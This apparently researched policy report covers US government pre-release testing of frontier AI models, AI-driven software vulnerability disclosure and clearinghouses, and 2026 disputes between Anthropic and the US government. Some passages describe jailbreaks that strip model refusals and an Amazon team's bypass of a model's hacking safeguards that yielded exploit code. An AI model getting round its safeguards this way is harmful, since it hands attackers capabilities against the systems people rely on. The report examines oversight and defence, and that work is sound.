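A frontier developer can let the government test a new model before releasing it to the public. The United States has two schemes for this. CAISI tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under agreements with individual companies. The June 2026 order added the second, led by the NSA, for models with strong hacking skills. Companies can decline to hand over a model under either scheme, and neither lets the government stop a release.

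### CAISI's agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The two companies later renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the five companies as every major American frontier developer, but that list omits Meta.

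The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. This helps CAISI because it is small and can borrow a weapons expert from another department for a week instead of employing one.

CAISI's position is insecure because Congress has never given it permanent legal standing and its leadership keeps changing. In April 2026 the administration pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, where he used to work. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months and that the head of NIST is now also acting director.

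### Why testers want weaker safeguards

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards include the training that makes a model refuse some requests and the filters that block dangerous answers.

A hypothetical example shows why testers want a version without safeguards. Testers give a model 100 hacking tasks. With the safeguards on, it refuses 90 and completes 6 of the other 10. With the safeguards off, it completes 60. Testers can use the 6 to estimate roughly what a criminal customer could get from the product today, and the 60 to estimate what he could get with a reliable jailbreak or what a thief could do with stolen weights, since someone who holds the weights can usually train the refusals away.

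Testers need scores both with and without safeguards. The score with safeguards can rise as soon as somebody publishes a new jailbreak, so testers also need the score without them, which depends on the model's underlying skill. On its own, though, the score without safeguards exaggerates the danger from ordinary use. The difference of 54 tasks between the two scores shows how much the developer relies on its safeguards, and so how much it should spend on making them hard to defeat.

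The test version is also more dangerous than the product, so the company has to trust the government to guard it.

### Classified tests

CAISI's agreements also allow tests in classified environments. A tester checking whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon can't paste classified material into an ordinary chatbot, because the developer's servers would record it and staff without clearances could read it. Testers therefore need to run the model on computers approved for classified material, and only people with clearances can see the full questions and answers.

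The developer may then learn only part of the result. Testers could tell it that the model gives too much help with one step of a process, but perhaps not which answers were correct. As with a tearline, the missing evidence makes the problem harder to fix and the finding harder to dispute, unless the company has employees with security clearances who understand the model.

### More than 40 evaluations

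By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. PYMNTS describes all of them as tests before release, but NIST uses the figure for work under the agreements, which also cover assessments after release. If all the evaluations took place after the first agreements in August 2024, CAISI completed about two a month.

The figure shows that companies hand over unreleased models and that CAISI has had a fair amount of practice testing. It doesn't show how many models CAISI tested, because it counts tests and a model may have been tested more than once. NIST also didn't say how long the tests took, what they found, or whether any developer changed or delayed a model as a result. It credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" but gives no examples.

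Outsiders now have even less information. In June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). AP reported that CAISI had stopped publishing them by November.

Testers can also miss a problem because of how they score a test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI agent testing, told AP that older methods score only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. Testers who don't read all the agent's steps won't notice a serious mistake along the way. He said there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

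### Section 3 of the June 2026 order

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for AI models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. In the same 60 days, they had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers.

The framework lets a developer:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model
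- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose those partners

Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, which should ease some of a company's worries about handing over a dangerous test version. But under the order's general provisions, nobody can use the order to sue the government, so a company that wants an enforceable promise of secrecy would need a separate contract.

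The director of the NSA makes the "determination" after consulting other officials. The term could mean setting the threshold or judging each model against it, and most commentators think it means both.

Section 3 ends with a clause that bars using the section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause protects developers from the voluntary framework becoming a licensing requirement, but it doesn't stop Congress from passing a licensing law or remove powers the government has under other laws.

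In early May, Tom's Hardware noted reports that the administration was considering a compulsory review before release, prompted by Anthropic's Mythos model. Later that month, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) described a plan for voluntary testing instead. On 21 May the White House shelved that draft, which had a 90-day access period. The final order cut the period to 30 days.

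The NSA kept its leading role after the changes. Nextgov/FCW cites a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should test models. The spy agencies seem to have won, at least for cyber capabilities, since the order lists the Commerce Department, through NIST, only as one of several offices to consult and doesn't mention CAISI.

### The unpublished framework

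The framework was due by 1 August, and a White House official told reporters the administration had finished it on time (Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Three days later, officials briefed a few companies and told them the White House would not publish it (Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*).

Even the leading developers seem to have seen little of the White House framework beforehand. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to an Axios report relayed by the Croatian news site tportal in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. But on the day of the briefing, Semafor's sources said that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both accounts could be true if the companies saw only an early or partial text.

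Little of the framework's content is public. Semafor expected it to mirror the tests already under way. The programme is known to exclude open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. The White House told developers this in August, on the same day that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI (Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026)).

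Excluding open-weight models is hard to defend on security grounds, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for these models than for any others. The order's text doesn't exclude them, so the administration could include them without a new order.

The government hasn't published a list of participants either. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency wants access to "all" models, but its deputy director wouldn't say in late August which companies had joined. Participants don't have to publish test results or disclose that they took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the company submitted its GPT-6 Astra model.

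Secrecy may keep companies from joining. People in the industry told Semafor that firms the White House didn't brief may not opt in because they know too little about the testing. These firms are probably smaller or newer developers, which have less experience with intelligence agencies and would benefit most from a public explanation.

### One model, step by step

This hypothetical example illustrates the process in the order. A developer plans to give its model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public six weeks later.

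| Step | What happens | Can the company decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Early question | In December the developer asks whether the model is likely to be a covered frontier model | Yes, it doesn't have to ask |
| Benchmark | The NSA runs its classified tests | Yes before release, by keeping the model to itself. Not once the public can use it |
| Designation | The NSA's director decides that the model passes the threshold | No |
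| Government access | Officials can use the model from 30 January | Yes, and it can offer fewer than 30 days |
| Choice of partners | The developer and officials agree on, say, ten utilities and banks | Yes, though the order doesn't settle who decides if they disagree |
| Partner access | From 1 March the partners use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems | Yes, the developer can skip this stage |
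| Public release | The developer releases the model on 12 April | The developer decides |

The government has the model for 72 days before the public does. The order's 30-day limit covers only the time before trusted partners receive the model, and the order doesn't limit how long partners can have it before the public does. Both periods matter equally to a developer that wants to release quickly.

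A company can refuse every step except designation. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, objects that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The developer may not learn the result, because the agencies share assessments only "as appropriate".

Koopman is right about the text, but the label has little effect by itself. It creates no duty under Section 3, and the NSA would struggle to assess an unreleased model without the developer's help. The label could matter more later if customers or insurers started asking about it or Congress used the definition in a binding law.

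Refusing access could also be harder than it seems, even though a developer can release a model without taking part. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". That is an overstatement if he means that companies need permission, but the government can put pressure on them in other ways. About ten days after Trump signed the order, officials restricted Anthropic's newest models in what the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, called a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners". Developers will presumably take that into account when deciding whether to refuse access.

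### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute also depends on companies' consent. Its budget is larger than CAISI's, at roughly $80 million a year if AP's comparison is right. But it probably has less leverage, because most of the leading developers are American and the British government is a much smaller customer for them than the US government is.

British intelligence agencies said they had access through the institute to Mythos, a model they wanted to study, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). So in Britain a civilian body deals with the developer and the intelligence agencies get access through that body, while the American order gives the NSA the leading role.

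The British arrangement has two advantages. It gives developers one main contact for every kind of risk, whereas American developers may have to deal with the NSA about hacking and CAISI about biology. A civilian institute can also publish its findings more easily, and the UK institute still publishes findings from some of its tests.

If a developer refuses, the institute can still test the model after release, as any customer could. But it would have to defeat the full safeguards before it could measure what the model can really do, and by then criminals could be trying to defeat them too.

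### Who checks the NSA?

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, October 2026) gives the most detailed criticism of Section 3. Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch a mistake.

Mistakes are quite likely for models near the threshold. Suppose a model counts as covered if it succeeds at at least half the tasks in a benchmark, and a certain model would succeed at 45% of such tasks in the long run. On a benchmark of 40 independent tasks, it would reach the threshold by luck nearly a third of the time. With 400 tasks, it would do so only about one time in 40. An outsider who can't see the benchmark doesn't know which of these error rates is closer to the real one.

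The government has a reasonable case for keeping at least the test questions secret. If they became public, they could end up in a model's training data, and the model might then pass from memory. A developer could also train a model to score just below a published threshold. The order also has the Treasury and CISA build the benchmark with the NSA.

To preserve secrecy, Liu would have the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as outside assessors. These research organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, work mainly for the government and already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services.

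FFRDCs don't depend on AI developers for money, so they have no financial reason to pass a model, but they are less independent of the government. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, already pays the centres that Liu names, and a centre might hesitate to tell an important sponsor that its benchmark is poor. The centres could still find technical errors, which is most of what the proposal needs. Time is probably the larger problem. Liu accepts that another assessor would add to the work, and the government has at most 30 days of early access.

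### Who gets to be a trusted partner?

The order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners beyond the general aims of secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. Elsewhere it says rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities might get access to covered models, but it doesn't guarantee them access.

Early access is worth money. A bank that gets a model a month before its competitors can repair its systems first, and may also learn to use the model for other work. Without published criteria, a bank that loses out can't tell whether officials had a security reason or simply preferred its rival.

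The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for choosing partners based on an organisation's function. These might cover what the organisation runs, how many people depend on it and how well it could protect the model. The criteria could be public without the partners' names, which there is good reason to keep secret because attackers could use them to work out where to look for an unreleased model. Developers also have a say in the choice, which makes political favouritism harder but doesn't stop a developer from favouring its own customers.

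This criticism seems to be the easiest to meet. Publishing the criteria would cost little and would reveal nothing about the benchmark.

### Too few testers

CAISI has $10 million a year for all its work. If five developers each released four important models in a year and CAISI spent its whole budget testing them, it would have $500,000 per model. That would have to cover specialists in hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as computing power, which can be expensive when an agent works on a task for hours and testers need to repeat the task many times. AP reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

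Developers can reduce the cost by running the model on their own computers for the testers, though this isn't possible for some classified tests. The NSA also has far more money and technical staff than CAISI. But Section 3 covers only cyber capabilities, so the NSA's resources don't help much with biological and chemical risks, which remain CAISI's responsibility.

Private evaluators could take over part of the work. Under the separate accord of September 2026, signatories agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year to monitor their models' safety, according to CNA. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked AP what role is left for government testing if companies use their own evaluators. The clearest role is running tests that need secret information. Government testers also don't work for the company, whereas AI companies can limit private evaluators' access or stop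 using them, as AP points out.

### A result that binds nobody

Even if the NSA finds that a model can break into power companies' networks, the developer can still release it the next day. People who want binding rules see this as the scheme's main weakness.

Supporters of voluntary testing can reply that the result is useful even if the developer ignores it. The government and the trusted partners learn about the danger before release and can start repairing their systems. A developer that released the model after a clear warning would also take a legal risk, because a victim could argue that the developer knew about the danger. But the victim would first have to find out about the warning, and both the benchmark and the framework are secret.

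A warning helps more when defenders can act on it quickly. Thirty days may be enough to fix a well-known program that updates itself, but probably not for a water utility with old equipment and two technicians. The utility would need the developer to delay the release or to release the model with stronger safeguards.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, MeriTalk reports. The review would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and would cover chemical, biological and radiological risks as well as hacking. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. The developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so even this compulsory scheme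 would work only if the NSA had enough testers to finish on time.

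## How do companies and government fix the software flaws that AI finds?

When an AI model finds a flaw in someone else's software, the model's developer normally tells the software's owner privately and allows time for a fix before publishing the details. Anthropic had reported about 5,000 flaws by November 2026, but owners had fixed only about one in eight. The US government launched a clearinghouse in July 2026 to sort such reports and pass on fixes, but it has apparently published no results.

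### Finding is faster than fixing

Finding a flaw makes people safer only once someone has confirmed it, written a fix (a patch) and installed the patch on the affected computers. Attackers may find the same flaw in the meantime. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than confirming them or writing and installing patches.

OpenAI used AI agents to search the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs Android phones and many cloud servers. The agents listed more than 2,300 possible flaws in 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux*. After testing them and removing duplicates, OpenAI had 948 that could give an attacker more control over a machine than they should have. The search cost about $1.21 million, or roughly $1,280 per flaw. These figures come from OpenAI, which was promoting an upcoming model. But the programmers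 who maintain the kernel had already patched 61 of the 948 by the time OpenAI finished, so other people were finding some of the same flaws.

The number of new flaws reported each month across all software doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google research described in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Google saw attackers use only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Defenders therefore gain more from first fixing the few flaws attackers are likely to use than from trying to fix everything, provided they can identify those few.

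It is less clear whether attacks are increasing. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. But Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws isn't growing from year to year.

Attackers can quickly exploit a newly published flaw. When an AI agent found one in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, one group was using it within four days of publication and five more within a week. A patch can also help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was.

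### Telling the owner first

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's owner, waits for a set period and then publishes it. This is a compromise between publishing at once, when attackers can use the flaw before a patch exists, and telling only the owner with no deadline, when the owner may never fix it.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* currently sets a 90-day deadline. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will generally allow 30 days for the more serious ones and 45 for the rest, with 14 extra days for an owner who is making progress. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. Once a patch is out, Anthropic usually holds back the full technical details for 30 days so users have time to install it.

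Anthropic also publishes a hash of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a text. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but when Anthropic releases the text, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. Publishing the hashes also lets outsiders count the findings without learning what they are.

### Project Glasswing

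Anthropic had already tested this kind of work with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported in March that an earlier Claude model had found 22 flaws in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity.

Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of the public. Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven attacks more likely. Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps including less careful ones, to build similar models soon, so it wanted to give defenders a head start.

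Anthropic's named launch partners were the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom and Apple, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It later gave access to another 150 organisations. Partners were to look for flaws in their own systems, examine finished programs without seeing the source code and practise breaking in, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic's Claude Mythos And 'Project Glasswing'*.

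Partners initially had to keep their findings confidential. *AI Cybersecurity Can't Wait for Washington* (Tews, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, reports that they had asked for this because they worried that disclosure would help attackers. In May, Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share flaws, tools and advice with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they follow the usual disclosure rules. A bank that finds a flaw in a widely used program can therefore help protect the program's other users.

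### How many flaws have owners fixed?

Anthropic's public figures cover only open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. They leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Apple found in their own products, so they are an incomplete measure of what Glasswing has achieved.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
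| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The May figures come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026). The share of patched flaws has doubled, but the backlog has grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Maintainers patched about three flaws a day between the two dates. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The true backlog is somewhat smaller because some of the reports are false alarms.

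The reported flaws are only part of what the models have found. By November they had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Anthropic says human review limits the pace. It has begun sending findings to maintainers without this review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for all of them. Unreviewed findings make up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports.

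Garrity counted far fewer fixes than Anthropic, finding only 217 in its public ledger, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). His total for reported flaws almost matches Anthropic's, so they disagree only about fixes. Some of the gap may be delay, since Anthropic updates the ledger in batches. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found a similar gap in September, with 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. Anthropic hadn't answered the magazine's questions when the article was published. Garrity's number isn't fully independent of Anthropic, because he counts entries in the company's own records.

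Maintainers' judgments are better evidence of the quality of the findings. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and another six were real but minor. One project is a small sample, and Anthropic's 94% counts duplicates and bugs that a maintainer would never bother to fix. Still, a figure that looks excellent to Anthropic can mean a lot of wasted time for a volunteer. By May, some maintainers had asked the company to slow down, according to a passage from its update that longform.social reposted.

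Anthropic's shorter deadlines could make this worse. If maintainers don't speed up, many deadlines in 2027 will pass before the flaw is fixed, and Anthropic will have to either publish the flaw or make an exception. It seems to have made exceptions already. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* identified ten undisclosed findings past the 90-day limit.

### What the clearinghouse does

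Section 2(d) of the June 2026 order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The White House announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days late. Its jobs are to avoid duplicate scans, confirm flaws, rank repairs and distribute patches.

Participants have to tell one another what they are scanning so that two companies don't both pay to search the same program. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, points out in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that this works only among participants, since other researchers will keep scanning whatever they like.

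Gold Eagle also checks incoming reports and merges duplicates. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, called worries about validation "probably a bit outdated" because companies had got better at sorting real flaws from nonsense. Stenberg's reports from less than three months later suggest Lorenc was too optimistic.

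Government can help more with ranking repairs, because it knows which flaws foreign spies are using and which industries criminals are targeting. But Moussouris doubts that one list can be right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. Government could sensibly say which flaws attackers are using and let each organisation decide which of its machines to fix first.

The experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive were most supportive of Gold Eagle's role in publicising patches. That role includes telling operators what else they can do if they can't install a patch, a common problem with specialised industrial equipment.

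Anyone can report a flaw, even anonymously, through a web platform called VINCE, according to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026). Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center runs the platform, and its analysts work with the software's owners. Moussouris says the center can't afford enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Gold Eagle would then have the same bottleneck as Anthropic. It also can't order anyone to install a patch.

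### Who has joined Gold Eagle?

Gold Eagle is a coordination group of leading AI developers and providers of essential services, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (*US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the group included developers of open-source AI models, which the government's testing programme excludes, but he didn't name them. SC Media expected Anthropic to take part (*White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

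The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank flaws. Since then the government has apparently not said how many it has confirmed or helped fix. Moussouris wanted repair times measured before Gold Eagle started, because otherwise nobody would know whether it helped.

One practical reason for Treasury to lead is that large banks were among the first to use Mythos. But Moussouris says software owners and researchers have spent decades building trust with the CERT Coordination Center, and Treasury has no such relationships. Banks may also hesitate to share flaws with Gold Eagle, because a cybersecurity lawyer warned that doing so could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits, according to Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*. The 2015 Act should remove much of that risk, but only while it remains in force.

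Companies also have private alternatives. The Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates disclosure, Chainguard's Athena organises findings, and IBM and Red Hat sell fixes through Lightwell. Lorenc hopes these organisations can all agree on whom to tell about each flaw, and in what order.

### One flaw on its way to a hospital

In this invented example, a model finds a serious flaw in a free code library that opens medical images. A rural hospital's X-ray viewer contains the library, but the hospital's staff have never heard of it.

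| Day | What happens | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model finds the flaw | |
| 21 | A security firm confirms it and reports it to the maintainer | Other findings are waiting for human review |
| 50 | The maintainer releases a patch | She is a volunteer with a pile of other reports |
| 80 | The viewer's manufacturer releases an updated version | It has to notice the patch, add it and test the viewer |
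| 110 | The hospital installs the update | Its only technician has to find a time when doctors can do without the viewer |

Suppose attackers compare the old and new versions of the library and have a working attack by day 54, leaving the hospital exposed for 56 days. Cutting the review from 21 days to 7 would make every later date, including the attack, two weeks earlier, so the hospital would still be exposed for 56 days. Faster review helps only against an attacker who would have found the flaw without seeing the patch.

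The publication rules don't fully protect the hospital either. Under Anthropic's policy, the full technical details would normally come out on day 80, which is 30 days before the hospital installs the update, though the policy allows a longer wait when a patch is unusually hard to install.

The quickest remedy is a warning. If someone tells the hospital on day 51 to keep the viewer off the internet until the update arrives, the hospital can protect it from remote attacks before any exist. Gold Eagle could send that warning only if it knew that the viewer contained the library, and often nobody has a full record of what is inside a product.

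### Should industry lead?

Tews argues that industry must lead on AI cybersecurity because threats change within hours and government can't keep up. Her main example is Glasswing, whose sharing rules Anthropic rewrote within weeks of the launch after deciding that secrecy had become riskier than openness. She thinks a federal agency would still have been drafting its comments. She wants government to follow closely behind industry. It would receive a constant flow of information from programmes like Glasswing, turn proven practice into standards, set minimum requirements, and fill gaps that companies can't or won't fill.

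The dates partly support her, since Gold Eagle opened 14 weeks after Glasswing. But it opened only six weeks after Trump signed the order, so more than half the delay came before the agencies had any instructions. The change to the sharing rules also only partly supports her, because Anthropic was correcting a restriction that it and its partners had chosen. And finding flaws quickly matters less when most of the reported flaws remain unfixed.

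One reply to Tews is that when industry leads, companies decide who is protected first. JPMorganChase had Mythos from the first day, while most community banks did not. The June 2026 order lets officials help choose the partners for later models. In Anthropic's defence, a fix to Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it, including the smallest bank. Such fixes don't help a water utility whose control software has few other users, because the big partners have little reason to scan that software.

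Small operators also need help that no AI developer is likely to pay for. Some rural hospitals may get access to covered models under the June 2026 order, but the hospital in the example needs a second technician, not another way to find flaws. The order also tells officials to look for grant money for "advanced AI vulnerability detection", which would produce more reports. Money for maintainers and for small operators' staff would probably do more good. Moussouris wants governments to fund maintainers and to consider making commercial software vendors liable for flaws.

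Some opponents of Gold Eagle still see a role for government. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, says the private sector is doing well and government doesn't need to step in. But he also wants CISA to rehire staff and rebuild its relationships with infrastructure operators.

The last objection is that a central list of unpatched flaws is itself a target. Moussouris asks why anyone would hack more than a thousand software projects and companies when a single break-in could yield all their flaws. This risk is serious, but companies create it too. Anthropic holds more than 31,000 candidate flaws that no outside firm has reviewed, and a thief with a capable model could work out which ones are real. Gold Eagle could limit the damage by taking only flaws that need national coordination, which is how Lorenc expects people to use it, and by deleting the technical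 details once the owner releases a patch.

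## What happens when government and a company disagree?

When voluntary cooperation fails, American officials can use older laws, and in 2026 they did so twice against Anthropic. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls, and Anthropic took its two newest models offline for more than two weeks. Two courts have reached opposite results on the designation, and no court appears to have ruled on the export controls.

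### The June suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and their report reached the government. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information on.

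Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, including foreigners inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

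On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

### What each side said about the risk

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said CAISI was responsible for such assessments (S&P Global, 2026).

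Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it. If that is right, the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

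Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted its product back, but anyone with access to the other models and the Amazon report could check the result. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

The government could still have been reasonably concerned. Anthropic itself describes the model behind Fable as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A safeguard that fails in a minor way may later fail in a serious one, and on 12 June officials may not have known how much the technique could bypass. This concern doesn't explain why the letter also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had access to most of the hacking capabilities that Fable's safeguards blocked.

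### The settlement

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks for dangerous requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

The company also made four promises:

- to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards
- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and show them its threat reports before publication
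- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for frontier developers

Lutnick wrote that he lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and cooperate with the government, according to a Reuters report carried by DW. Some of these commitments continued existing work. The published accounts don't describe what would happen if Anthropic broke a promise, though the Commerce Department could presumably reimpose restrictions by sending another letter.

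### How an order without licences led to a licence

Commerce acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The law lets it send a company a private "is informed" letter saying it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often sent such letters about chip sales to China, usually concerning particular buyers. A ban covering every foreigner was unprecedented.

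The legal basis is open to question. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but Fable's weights never left Anthropic's control. Users only sent requests and received answers. Reddie says it is unsettled whether giving them that access counts as exporting the model.

Four House members, two from each party, asked in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether Commerce had followed the law's process for controlling an emerging technology, which includes consulting other agencies and notifying the public. Kessler later said that other agencies had not conducted a review and that this kind of letter didn't require one.

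None of this contradicted Trump's order of 2 June 2026, which disclaims licensing only in its section on frontier models and leaves agencies' other legal powers alone. The order created no licence requirement, but Commerce imposed one under another law ten days later. It formally covered only foreigners' access, but because Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans, it worked much like a licence requirement for releasing the model at all.

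Kessler then told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's voluntary path. Anthropic could hardly have followed that path in June, because the framework wasn't due until August.

### The Pentagon's designation

The earlier dispute was about contract terms. In late 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons and that surveillance law hadn't kept up with AI.

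On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) points out that this was odd, because one threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security.

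Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. The formal designations, under two different laws, were dated 3 March. The next day a senior Pentagon official told Anthropic in an email about the contract that "we are very close here."

Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court.

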